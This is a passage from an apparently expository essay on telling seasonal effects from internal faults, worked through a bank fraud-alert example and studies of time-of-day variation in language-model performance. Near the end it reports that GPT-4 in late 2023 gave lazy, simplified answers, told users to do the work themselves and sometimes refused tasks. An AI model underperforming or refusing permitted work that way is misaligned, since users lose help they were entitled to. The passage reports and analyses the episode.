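which means any probability above 2.5%.

| What the bank knows | Probability of a fault | Expected loss without an investigation |
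|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 2.2% | €9,000 |
| Alarm | 32% | €129,000 |
| Alarm and busy season | 14% | €58,000 |
| Alarm, busy season and passed test | 5% | €20,000 |
| Alarm and busy season, if busy seasons bring faults | 34% | €134,000 |
| The same, with a passed test | 14% | €55,000 |

The bank should investigate after every alarm in the table, including the one followed by a passed test. With independent causes, even a busy season that was certain to set off the alarm would leave a 10% chance of a fault, four times the threshold. At these costs, the bank could never justify skipping an investigation just by showing that an alarm was to be expected; it would need evidence about the size of the rise or about the system itself. With independent causes, a single test could be enough if it caught at least 86% of faults.

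Without an alarm, the probability of a fault is 2.2%, just below the threshold. A busy season doesn't change it, because independent causes in a noisy-OR model stay independent when the effect is absent.

Real investigations are less effective than this one. If an investigation finds only 80% of faults, the threshold rises to 3.1%. If half the loss has already happened when the investigation starts, the threshold is 5%, and the bank with a passed test roughly breaks even.

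The 10% prior is the least certain number, because no available incident figures show how often faults cause rises like this. The bank can instead calculate how low the prior must be before an investigation stops being worthwhile. If the causes are independent, that threshold is about 1.7% after a confirmed busy season, and about 5% after a passed test as well. A team can discuss whether its system has a fault in more than one month in 60 without agreeing on an exact prior.

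### The single-cause fallacy

The *fallacy of the single cause* is to infer from "X caused Y" that X was the only cause of Y. The bank would commit it if it found that Christmas shopping raised the number of flags and concluded that the system must be sound.

This reasoning is invalid because a busy season and a software bug can occur together. In the model, about one in seven busy months with an alarm also has a fault. Confirming a busy season would rule out a fault only if exactly one cause could be present at a time. An engineer who finds a fault can make the same mistake, since a second fault may have contributed to the rise.

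A fault can also be present without having caused the alarm. Most of the remaining 14% chance of a fault is the 10% chance that the bank had in any month. A busy season might have set off the alarm by itself while an unrelated fault was blocking honest customers.

### How people judge competing causes

In experiments, people who learn that one cause was present often don't lower their estimate of another cause enough. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, told participants about coins tossed in separate rooms and a light bulb that turned on if at least one coin landed heads. With two fair coins, a lit bulb raises the probability that the first coin landed heads from 50% to 67%. Learning that the second coin landed heads should bring it back to 50%, a fall of 17 percentage points. The average estimate in a group of 51 people moved by about one point.

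Another group of 47 participants had coins that landed heads 20% and 10% of the time. Their estimates should have fallen by 51 and 26 points, but fell by only 14 and 11. Most people in both groups understood that the coins were independent, so a belief that one coin influenced the other doesn't explain the errors.

Participants also adjusted too little in the opposite direction. If the bulb is on and the second coin landed tails, the first coin must have landed heads, but the two groups put the probability of heads at only 77% and 78% on average. A bank team that reasoned like this would worry too much about a fault after confirming a busy season, and too little after ruling one out. The second error could be serious, because without a busy season the probability of a fault in the bank's model is 82%.

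People may judge small changes in probability less accurately than large ones. Cruz and colleagues asked 37 people about a fictional disease carried by three kinds of mosquito. Participants judged whether new information about one kind of bite made another more likely, less likely or neither. When the probability should have fallen by about 4 points, only 35% of answers were right, about what guessing would produce. When it should have risen by about 16 points, 66% were right. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of size from that of direction, because the small change was a fall and the large one a rise, but the study's other conditions also suggested that size mattered.

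Three experiments in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* (Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado, 2019) found a mistake closer to the single-cause fallacy. People treated evidence as worthless if two competing explanations predicted it equally well. They reasoned as though anything that supports one explanation must count against the other, which is correct only if exactly one of them is true. In the bank's model, the alarm raises the probability of a busy season from 30% to 74% and that of a fault from 10% to 32%. The new figures add up to more than 100% because both can be true. The error persisted despite the researchers' attempts to correct it, according to *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science.

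Weak explaining away would leave operators too suspicious of a fault, while zero-sum reasoning could lead them to dismiss it. Judging problems about coins and mosquitoes is also very different from judging an alarm in a production system, where the people deciding may have built the model and may have to work through the holiday if they find a fault.

If operators ask a language model for a diagnosis, it may make different errors than a person would. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models the same 11 causal questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. When the effect had occurred, the students rated one cause only about 10 points less likely if the other cause was present than if it was absent. Most models showed a much larger difference. The questions gave no base rates, so they had no single correct answer,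 and the larger difference was not necessarily more accurate.

Most of the models also gave less weight than the students did to causes the question didn't mention. This could matter if an operator asks whether a rise came from Christmas shopping or a recent software release, and the real cause is a broken data feed.

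## How is a seasonal explanation tested?

When an alarm goes off in a busy season, there is still a considerable chance of a fault, but the details of the rise can change that estimate. A *seasonal pattern* is a rise and fall that recurs with a fixed period, such as a day, a week or a year. The bank can test whether Christmas shopping caused its rise by checking whether the rise started at the right time, was about the right size, appeared in the right inputs and customers, and ends when the season does.

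### What Christmas shopping predicts

The table compares two explanations of the 31% rise. One is a change in the mix of payments. The other is the app version that sends amounts in cents, which makes some ordinary payments look like large online purchases.

| | Christmas shopping caused the whole rise | The new app version caused the whole rise |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Around Black Friday | When customers began to install the new version |
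| Size | Similar to earlier Novembers | Depends on how many customers have the new version |
| Large online purchases as a share of recorded payments | Rises from 10% to 17.75% | Rises from 10% to 10.31% |
| Share of large online purchases that the model flags | Stays at 4.6% | Rises from 4.6% to about 7.5% |
| Customers with extra flags | Shoppers on every app version | Customers on the new version only |
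| End | After the holidays | When somebody fixes the app |

The flag rate among large online purchases is an especially useful check because it requires no data from earlier years. If only the mix of payments changed, the model should flag the same proportion of each kind of payment as it did in October. Gifts may differ a little from other large purchases, so the 4.6% rate could move slightly, but a rise to 7.5% would need another explanation.

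A seasonal explanation also implies that some numbers should stay the same. *Keeping ML Models Honest*, a blog post by an engineer who runs models in Indian financial services, reports that card transactions can rise three- to fivefold in the week of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. Spending on jewellery, electronics and travel jumps, while groceries and utility bills stay flat. If utility payments jumped too, festival shopping would be a poor explanation. An input that stays flat when it should jump is also suspicious, because its data feed may have frozen before the festival.

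How much the starting date matters depends on the season. Black Friday follows a fixed rule, so a wrong date is strong evidence against it, and a jump on 3 November probably has another cause. The timing of flu season varies from year to year, so a wrong date is only weak evidence against flu. In *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints*, a later-than-average flu season produced a long run of forecast errors because the baseline put the peak in respiratory complaints at its usual time.

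The return to normal takes longest to check. If flags are still high in February, Christmas is a poor explanation, but by then a fault would have had three months to do damage. Even a return to normal doesn't rule out a fault, since a routine software update in January could have fixed an unnoticed one.

### Predictions made in advance

The bank should write these predictions down before November, because it is much easier to find a match afterwards.

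Suppose that a fault unrelated to shopping is equally likely to start on any of November's 30 days. If the bank predicted in October that flags would start to rise within a day of Black Friday, the fault would have a 3 in 30, or 10%, chance of matching by luck. If the bank instead made no prediction and looked through the calendar in December, it might accept any of five events, such as a payday or a big football match, with the same leeway. If the five three-day windows don't overlap, they cover 15 of the 30 days, and the chance of a lucky match rises to 50%.

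Assuming a seasonal surge is certain to match the date whether or not the bank predicted it, a match multiplies the odds of a surge over an internal fault by 10 if the bank predicted the date, but by only 2 if it did not. Real faults may cluster before holidays, so even a match with an advance prediction could raise the odds by less than a factor of 10.

The bank should also write down which results would count against the explanation. Otherwise, a team that expected a 20% rise can attribute a 31% rise to an unusually good Christmas, or a 9% rise to a slow one.

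### Which earlier period to compare with

The engineer who described Diwali learned about reference windows from the failure of a first monitor, which raised an alarm whenever an input's PSI exceeded 0.25. At the first Diwali after launch, it flagged 14 of the model's 22 inputs, although the engineer reports that predictions were accurate and business metrics healthy. After the third false alarm, the operations team began to ignore all alerts.

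If the reference window is the previous 90 days and contains no festival, a festival will always look like drift. The same month last year is a better reference, but it can mislead if the business has changed since then, for example if customers have adopted a new payment system. The engineer now compares each October with the Octobers of several earlier years, adjusted for trend. This requires at least two or three years of data.

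The post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the bank. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) document their case better in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*. They studied in-shop payments with Belgian cards on 92 days from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested how well it identified which day another 10,000 payments came from. The better it did, the more the two days differed. They then grouped similar days.

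The four groups almost matched the calendar. The first contained working days, the second Saturdays and most Fridays, the third Sundays and public holidays, and the fourth the weekdays of the Easter school holidays. Ascension Day is always a Thursday, but its payments resembled those of a Sunday, when most shops are closed. A monitor that compared Ascension Day with the previous Thursday would probably raise a false alarm.

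Three months of data can't show a yearly pattern, and Lucas and colleagues matched the groups to the calendar after looking at the data. But public holidays are few and their dates are known in advance, so they are unlikely to have been grouped with the Sundays by chance.

*Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* uses a simulation to estimate how many false alarms a monitor raises if it ignores the season. Three detectors were set to raise one false alarm per 400 observations on average, but on seasonal data they raised one every 100 to 197. Versions that adjusted for the season came within 2% of the target, though a real operator would have to estimate the seasonal pattern first.

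A seasonal reference window can also hide faults. The code in *Keeping ML Models Honest* first compares an input with the previous 90 days. If it finds a change, it compares the input with the same month in earlier years and labels the change seasonal if the PSI from this second comparison is below 0.25. This threshold is loose, since a PSI of 0.051 can accompany a 31% rise in the bank's flags. If an input matches the previous 90 days, the code clears it without the second comparison, so it would miss a feed that had frozen before the festival.

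### Subtracting the season

Instead of comparing whole periods, analysts can estimate the seasonal effect and subtract it. This is called *decomposition*. It splits a series into three parts:

observed value = trend + seasonal effect + remainder

Analysts estimate the trend by averaging each month with its neighbours over a full year, so that the seasonal ups and downs cancel out. They then subtract the trend and average what is left across all Novembers to get the seasonal effect for November. Subtracting the seasonal effect as well leaves the remainder, which is a kind of *residual*, the part of a shift left over after subtracting the proposed explanation.

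Suppose the bank's trend is 1.00% and its flag rate is typically 0.20 percentage points higher in November. If this November's rate is 1.31%, the residual is 1.31 − 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.11 percentage points, or 1,100 flags per million payments. The bank should estimate the seasonal effect without this November's data. If flags rose by 18%, 20% and 22% in earlier Novembers, the average rise is 20%, leaving 11 points of this year's 31% rise unexplained. Including this year raises the average to 22.75% and leaves only 8.25 points, because part of the unexplained rise is then counted as seasonal.

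If seasonal swings grow with the level of the series, analysts multiply the three parts instead of adding them. This choice can affect whether any of a shift is left unexplained. Suppose the bank's normal flagged share had doubled to 2.00%, and November's share was 2.40%. The additive version gives 2.20%, leaving 0.20 points unexplained. The multiplicative version gives 2.00% × 1.2, or 2.40%, which matches the November figure.

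*Detecting Unexpected Drift in Time Series Features*, from the monitoring company Arthur, recommends running drift tests on the residuals of the inputs rather than on their raw values. This should remove many alarms caused by holidays, but it can create others. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data*, a study of Ross River virus, describes a detector that signalled an outbreak every year when the main season began. Removing the regular seasonality stopped the annual signals but produced many short ones.

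*Seasonal differencing* is simpler. Penn State's *Seasonal Models*, a university course page, defines it for monthly data as this month's value minus the value 12 months earlier. If there is also a trend, analysts can take the change since last month and subtract the same change a year ago:

(this November − this October) − (last November − last October)

If the bank flagged 0.95% of payments last October and 1.16% last November, the result is (1.31 − 1.00) − (1.16 − 0.95), or 0.10 points. That is close to the 0.11 from decomposition, but it uses only one earlier year. It also combines four noisy numbers, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single month's figure. A fault that has added the same amount every month for more than a year cancels out of the calculation.

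### Looking for a repeating cycle

Decomposition and differencing assume that analysts already know the period of the cycle. Two other methods can help them find it.

One test is autocorrelation at lags longer than one day. If flags follow a weekly cycle, each day's value should correlate strongly with the values 7, 14 and 21 days earlier. A trend raises the correlation at all short lags, so the bank should first remove the trend and then check that the correlation is clearly higher at 7 days than at 6 and 8.

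The test for a yearly cycle in monthly data correlates each month's value with the value 12 months earlier (lag 12). With 36 months of data, chance can easily produce correlations between about -0.33 and 0.33, so three years can reveal only a strong pattern. A high correlation would show that values usually vary with the time of year, but not that the season accounts for all of this November's rise.

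*Fourier analysis* represents a series as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each. A weekly rhythm appears as a peak at a period of seven days. Because random data also produce peaks, analysts need a threshold. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) set one for about three months of test scores, taken every three hours, by shuffling the scores 1,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. Shuffling kept the values but destroyed any pattern in time. A peak in the original scores counted as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled results at the same frequency.

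This procedure can produce false peaks in two ways. First, the analysis covered almost 90 frequencies, each with its own 5% threshold, so about four would pass by chance even if nothing were periodic. Analysts could avoid this by measuring each peak relative to what is usual at its frequency, recording only the highest in each shuffled series, and setting a single threshold from those. Second, shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring values, so a series that drifts slowly up and down without any cycle can have higher peaks at long periods than the shuffled versions.

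Tschisgale and Wulff also show why it helps to predict the peaks first. They expected a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which should produce peaks near 21 hours, 24 hours, 28 hours and 7 days. They found peaks at 21.0 hours and 7.3 days, but the peak expected at 28 hours appeared at 30.9, and there was none at 24 hours. They attributed the shifted peak to limited resolution and the missing one to the way the daily rhythm changes over the week. Both explanations are plausible, but they support the theory less than the match at 21 hours does.

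Fourier analysis may not be worth the trouble for many operators. O'Reilly's *Dealing with Trends and Seasonality*, a chapter from a book on monitoring, argues that most machine data contain no strong frequencies except over weeks or months, and that moving averages and differencing can do the useful parts of the same work.

### Is 31% too large for Christmas?

The average of the earlier rises is 20%, but no November matches the average exactly. To judge whether 31% is unusual, the bank needs a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the next value with a stated probability. Nau (2014), in *Review of basic statistics and the simplest forecasting model*, gives the formula for the simplest case:

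prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of earlier years and s is the standard deviation of their rises, which measures how much the rises differ from one another. The 1 under the root accounts for the variation between years, and the 1/n for the uncertainty about the true mean. The multiplier t comes from a standard table of the t distribution, at n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when n is small, because a few years give only a rough estimate of s.

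For rises of 18%, 20% and 22%, the mean is 20%, the standard deviation (s) is 2 percentage points, and t for a 95% prediction interval is 4.303. The interval is 20 ± 4.303 × 2 × √(4/3), or about 10% to 30%.

| Earlier November rises | s | t | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, 22% | 2.83 | 12.706 | −24% to 64% |
| 18%, 20%, 22% | 2.00 | 4.303 | 10% to 30% |
| 18%, 18%, 20%, 22%, 22% | 2.00 | 2.776 | 14% to 26% |

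With only two earlier years, the interval is so wide that a team could truthfully report that a 60% rise was within the expected seasonal range. With three years, this year's 31% rise falls just outside the interval, and with five it falls well outside.

The formula assumes that each year's rise is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Three values are far too few to check this. The formula also leaves out what Nau calls model risk, the risk that the model is wrong. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that such intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests.

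So the bank should not give much weight to the extra percentage point. If the assumptions hold, a rise at least this far from the average would occur by chance in about 4% of years. A 99% interval would run from −3% to 43% and include this rise.

A rise outside the interval could still come from an unusually busy Christmas. The bank can check this against the mix of payments. Large online purchases would have to make up 15% of payments to explain a 20% rise, and 17.75% to explain a 31% rise. If shops' own sales figures imply a share close to 15%, the other 11 points of a 31% rise need another cause.

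A rise inside the interval doesn't rule out a fault either. If shopping added the usual 20%, a fault could add almost 10 percentage points, or nearly 1,000 flags per million payments, without pushing the total outside the interval. In a slow year when shopping added only 12%, a fault could add almost 18 points.

### Holidays that move and patterns that grow

Black Friday can fall on any date from 23 to 29 November, which leaves between two and eight days in the month, counting Black Friday itself. Suppose a bank receives the same number of payments every day and flags 1% of them before Black Friday and 2% from then on. It would flag 1.27% of November's payments in a year with the earliest date and 1.07% in a year with the latest, even though customers behaved the same way in both years.

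Diwali fell on 12 November in 2023 and on 20 October in 2025. The code in *Keeping ML Models Honest* stores its seasonal baselines by calendar month, so it would compare October 2025, which included Diwali, with October 2023, which did not. Operators can avoid this by counting days from the holiday, for example by comparing the week after Black Friday with the week after Black Friday in earlier years.

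Ordinary months also differ in their number of business days. *Unseasonal Seasonals?* (Wright, 2013), a study of American employment statistics, includes this number and the date of Easter among the effects that seasonal adjustment should remove. The bank's mix of payments could differ between a November with four weekends and one with five.

The seasonal effect may also change over time. Wright found that employment at courier firms still jumped every December after seasonal adjustment, apparently because people were doing more of their Christmas shopping online and the adjustment did not yet reflect this. The same trend could make the bank's November rise larger every year. If its earlier rises came in the order 18%, 20%, 22%, a straight line through them predicts 24% for this year, which leaves 7 percentage points to explain instead of 11. But three years of data are not enough to tell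 a trend from chance.

More years of data would help with this but could introduce other problems. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) presents evidence that both legitimate and fraudulent online card payments at a major French bank changed between 2018 and the end of 2021. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review of disease surveillance methods, recommends against simply adding older years to a baseline, because data collection and reporting change over time.

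Public health agencies have a standard method for this problem. The UK Health Security Agency's weekly system, described by Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, fits five years of disease counts with

log(expected count) = constant + growth × week number + effect of the time of year

The growth term allows for a rising or falling trend, and the logarithm makes the seasonal effect scale with the level. The system then calculates a score:

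(observed − expected) / (threshold − expected)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. If the bank used the upper end of its three-year interval as the threshold, its score would be (31 − 20)/(29.9 − 20), or about 1.1.

Covid changed disease counts so quickly that five years of history were of little use. Simms and colleagues therefore built a daily version with a 42-day baseline that ended about two weeks before the current day. It allowed for differences between days of the week but not for the time of year. A bank that used such a short baseline after a major change in its business could still test for a weekly pattern, but it would have no evidence of how Christmas normally affects its data.

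### Old faults in the baseline

If something went wrong last November, a seasonal baseline may treat it as part of a normal November. In an example from O'Reilly, an outage leads a model to predict another in the next cycle, so normal service sets off a false alarm. This is especially likely when the seasonal part of a forecast repeats the last year of the estimate, which OTexts' textbook chapter *Forecasting with decomposition* describes as the usual method.

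An old fault can also hide a new one. Suppose the bank's earlier rises were 18%, 20% and 40%, and a fault caused half of last year's 40%. The average is now 26% and the standard deviation about 12 points, so the 95% prediction interval runs from −34% to 86%. This year's 31% is only 5 points above the average and looks normal. If the bank discards the faulty year, it has two years left and an interval from −3% to 41%, which still includes 31%. It would have to estimate last year's rise without the fault or wait for more data.

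Wright measured this effect in American employment figures. The worst job losses of the 2008–09 recession came between November and March, so the standard method overestimated the normal winter drop in employment. In later years, it therefore overstated employment in the first half of the year and understated it in the second. To estimate the error, Wright replaced the recession's actual job losses with a hypothetical steady decline and repeated the adjustment. The two versions differed by slightly more than 100,000 jobs at first, and the gap shrank over the following years. A bank could use the same technique to estimate how much an old incident still affects its baseline.

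Statisticians can reduce the distortion from unusual months by marking them as outliers, which excludes them from the seasonal estimate. *Reasonable Seasonals?* (2021), a post by David Lucca and Wright on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did this during Covid. The bureau marked April 2020 as an outlier by hand in sectors that contained about 90% of employment. Lucca and Wright estimated that the remaining distortion would overstate job growth by roughly 90,000 a month in March and April 2021.

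Other researchers end the baseline before the disruption. *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a Japanese study, used only baseline data from before 2020. This keeps the disruption out of the baseline, but the baseline becomes more outdated every year.

Automatic corrections can help, but they are less reliable for long incidents. The British outbreak system gives less weight to past weeks that were far above expectation. Wright notes that the American method's automatic outlier treatment handled only single unusual months, so it did not correct for a recession that lasted all winter. A bank can mark old faults by hand if it keeps a dated record of incidents. But it can't mark a fault it never found, and if such a fault caused extra flags last November, they remain in the baseline as if Christmas shopping had caused them.

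## Can an internal fault follow the calendar?

An internal fault can recur daily, weekly or every November, and would then pass many of the checks for a seasonal pattern. A match with the calendar shows when a cause acts, but not whether it lies in the bank's customers or its software.

Suppose a program should recompute each customer's usual spending every night, but a scheduling error makes it run only on the first of each month. In November, a customer's average payment rises from €60 to €90. A €180 gift is twice the customer's recent average but three times the outdated figure the model receives, so it looks more suspicious than it should. As Christmas shopping picks up, the stored figures fall further behind and the model flags more payments. The extra flags start around Black Friday, affect customers on every version of the app, and come back the next year.

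Two signs would reveal this fault. The model would flag more than the usual 4.6% of large online purchases, which a change in the mix of payments can't explain. The extra flags would also drop on 1 December, when the program runs again, even though people are still shopping.

### Internal causes that repeat

The table lists four internal causes of recurring patterns and a way to test for each.

| Internal cause | Why it repeats | A test for it |
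|---|---|---|
| Serving software that works differently under heavy load | Traffic peaks at the same hours | Add servers and see whether the pattern weakens |
| A scheduled job, such as a nightly data refresh | It runs on a timetable | Move the job and see whether the pattern moves too |
| Regular software releases | A team releases on the same weekday | Skip a release and see whether the pattern skips a week |
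| A language model that reacts to the date | The prompt includes today's date | Change the date in the prompt and nothing else |

These tests work because operators can change their own timetables and check whether the flags move too, which they can't do with external events such as Christmas. Without such a test, telling two internal causes apart can be as hard as telling an internal cause from an external one.

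*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of outages at web, cloud and gaming services, found that web and cloud services fail more often on weekdays than at weekends. It conjectures that new software releases are the cause, reasoning that hardware and users do not change from one day of the week to the next. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) also found fewer failures at weekends, but suggests that the cause is lower load, since many customers use these services for work.

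The first study's argument against load is weak, because use does change over the week. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that requests to a language-model service peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and fell at weekends. But neither study tested its explanation. Some online shops could provide a test, because they stop releasing software before Christmas, just as their traffic peaks. If failures fell in those weeks, releases would be the better explanation, and if they rose, load would be.

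### One physics question, 6,930 answers

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for a repeating pattern in a language model's performance while keeping its input the same. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours. They used the same fixed version of the model, instructions and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Technical problems stopped the queries for about a day in October, which left 6,930 answers.

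The question is about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs, depending on how they are connected. Only one of its four statements is true. Answers received 0.25 points for each statement judged correctly, and the average score was 0.632 out of 1.

Scores showed no significant upward or downward trend over the three months, but they tended to be higher between 6:00 and 18:00 German time than at night, and lower on Sundays and Mondays than on other days. Fourier analysis showed six significant peaks, at periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff calculate that these cycles account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. When they added the six waves together, the highest and lowest points were 0.139 apart.

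The question never changed, so users could not have caused a cycle by asking harder questions at certain hours. If the cycle is real, it arose inside the service, even if outside traffic determined its timing. An operator who saw the same cycle in live traffic could easily have attributed it to a different mix of users at night.

### Is the cycle real?

The study's figures suggest that most of the variation was chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If GPT-4o's performance never changed, averages of ten independent answers would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The actual figure was 0.083. Chance would therefore produce about 98% of the variance in the averages, leaving 2% for everything else, including any cycle. Both standard deviations are estimates, so the remainder could be as high as about 14%, which is still less than the 20% that Tschisgale and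 Wulff attribute to the cycles.

Their 20% estimate is probably too high because noise also produces peaks. About four peaks would pass their threshold by chance, and if those were as strong as the peaks they found, they would account for almost 14% of the variance.

The peaks also only partly match the theory of a daily rhythm that changes over the week. There is no peak at 24 hours, and one is at 30.9 hours instead of 28. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the shifted peak to limited resolution, but with their settings they also measured the strength at 27.6 and 29.2 hours, which are both closer to the prediction. They explain the peaks at 9.6 and 8.6 hours as combinations of the weekly cycle with faster components of the daily one, but the theory allows so many combinations that it could fit a chance peak almost anywhere.

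None of this rules out a smaller cycle. The simplest way to look for one would be to choose two sets of hours in advance and compare their average scores. With as many answers as this study collected, that comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02. The existing data can't fairly test the day and night hours above, because Tschisgale and Wulff noticed the difference between them only after looking at the scores.

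### Was it server load?

Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that heavy traffic makes GPT-4o's answers worse. A provider short of computing power could save time by shortening prompts, sending some requests to a compressed version of the model, or letting the model choose from fewer words, and each of these could lower the quality of the answers. If OpenAI did any of this, it would be an internal change whose timing followed the working day.

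Demand for language models has a daily rhythm. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted models, found that requests were lowest around 6 to 8 in the morning and highest around 3 to 4 in the afternoon. The times of day in the GPT-4o study partly fit the idea that heavy demand lowers scores. Scores were highest at 9:00 in Germany, when it is night across most of North America, where Tschisgale and Wulff believe most of ChatGPT's users live. The days of the week fit less well, because Sunday's scores were among the worst even though demand is usually low on weekends.

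The researchers had no data on OpenAI's load and say their reasoning is speculative. They suggest running the same test on a model hosted on a private computer. If shared servers cause the cycle, it should disappear there.

### How other people's requests can change an answer

Load can also change a model's answers without any decision by the provider. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and heavier traffic usually means larger batches. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The order can affect the result because computers round. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1.

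These errors are usually harmless. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if its two best candidates are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one it picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice turned off and got 80 different answers, according to a forum summary of its article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. After the company replaced the calculations that depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes the company's conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers.

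But larger batches would produce a cycle in average scores only if they made answers worse, not just different, and there is little sign that they do. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small models under different combinations of batch size and hardware. With random word choice turned off, one model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 combinations. With random word choice turned on and 64 runs averaged, every model's accuracy varied by less than one point across six combinations. Tschisgale and Wulff also used random word choice and averaged many answers, so rounding errors are an unlikely cause of a swing of 0.139.

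The errors may not grow with traffic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared batches of 2 to 64 requests on a small model. Batching disturbed the model's calculations, but the typical size of the disturbance varied by only 3% across these batch sizes and was identical for batches of 16, 32 and 64.

They also found that the disturbance can disappear at particular input lengths and batch sizes. With inputs of 384 tokens, about 54% of the model's steps changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in a batch of 32. With 512 tokens, nothing changed at any of the three batch sizes. An operator who tested only with a 512-token prompt could conclude that load had no effect, even though it affected users with shorter prompts.

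Rounding errors can still matter where a single answer counts, such as a model's decision to refuse a dangerous request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent three small models the same prompts individually and in batches. An automatic scorer found that batching changed the result for 0.51% of the safety prompts. Kadadekar then checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a larger set of 15 models, 159 changes went from answering to refusing and 81 from refusing to answering, so batching made these models more cautious on balance.

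When Kadadekar reran 55 of the sensitive cases, 22 changed with standard software and none changed with software that gives the same result for every batch size. Providers rarely use such software because it is slow. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed this consistency cut the speed of a batch of 11 by 56%.

### Retests by other researchers

No other study has repeated the GPT-4o experiment closely enough to confirm or refute a daily cycle. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) tests 16 language models, most of them daily, on about a hundred short tasks. Over two weeks in August 2026, all the models' scores fluctuated from day to day, and none showed a steady trend. The tests always ran at 2:00 a.m., so they could not show whether scores differ between morning and evening, and two weeks is too short to establish a weekly cycle. The two DeepSeek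 models' scores varied the most. These models can't process images, so they took only the text tasks, about a third of the total. That may explain the variation, because an average over fewer tasks fluctuates more by chance.

Two other studies found little change, but they also weren't designed to find a daily cycle. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because of lower load, but the quality of its results stayed about the same. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-5.4 the same 164 programming tasks in April and May and again in August. The model solved 93% of them the first time and 92% the second, a difference that chance could easily explain.

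If heavy load made answers much worse, the weekend runs should have shown some improvement. But five days of data from one model is only weak evidence, and a provider could treat other models differently.

### The "winter break" of December 2023

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave simplified answers, told users to do the work themselves, and sometimes refused tasks. OpenAI wrote on X that the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix, Semafor reported in *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* The company also said it had not updated the model since 11 November, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

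Some users suggested that ChatGPT was imitating people's tendency to do less work in December. It might have learned this pattern from its training text, and its instructions included the current date. If so, its answers would get shorter every December even if the users, the questions and the software stayed the same. A comparison with the previous December would then support a seasonal explanation, even though the cause was the model's reaction to the date in its instructions.

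Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal-data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave it the same programming task many times, telling it that it was May in half the runs and December in the other half. In the results, which Willison quoted on his blog, the 477 May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 December answers averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. The p-value was about 0.0000002.

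Some users could not reproduce the result. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". Chance is unlikely to produce such a low p-value if the answers were independent and the two groups ran under the same conditions. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a repeat with 80 answers per group would miss a real difference of this size more than 40% of the time.

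Even if Lynch was right, the date probably wasn't the main cause of the complaints. An answer that is 5% shorter is very different from a refusal to do the task. The complaints also began in November, before the date in the instructions could have been in December. The 11 November update is another possible cause, and OpenAI's statement that nothing had changed since then doesn't rule it out. The company also said that a change may degrade only some prompts, which makes it hard to detect.

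In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo and said it was intended to reduce "laziness", meaning cases where the model doesn't complete a task. The company never published an explanation of the cause, so nobody outside it knows whether the season contributed.

### Google Flu Trends

A model can also follow a season closely without measuring what it is supposed to measure. From 2008, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, so a good estimate would have given earlier warning.

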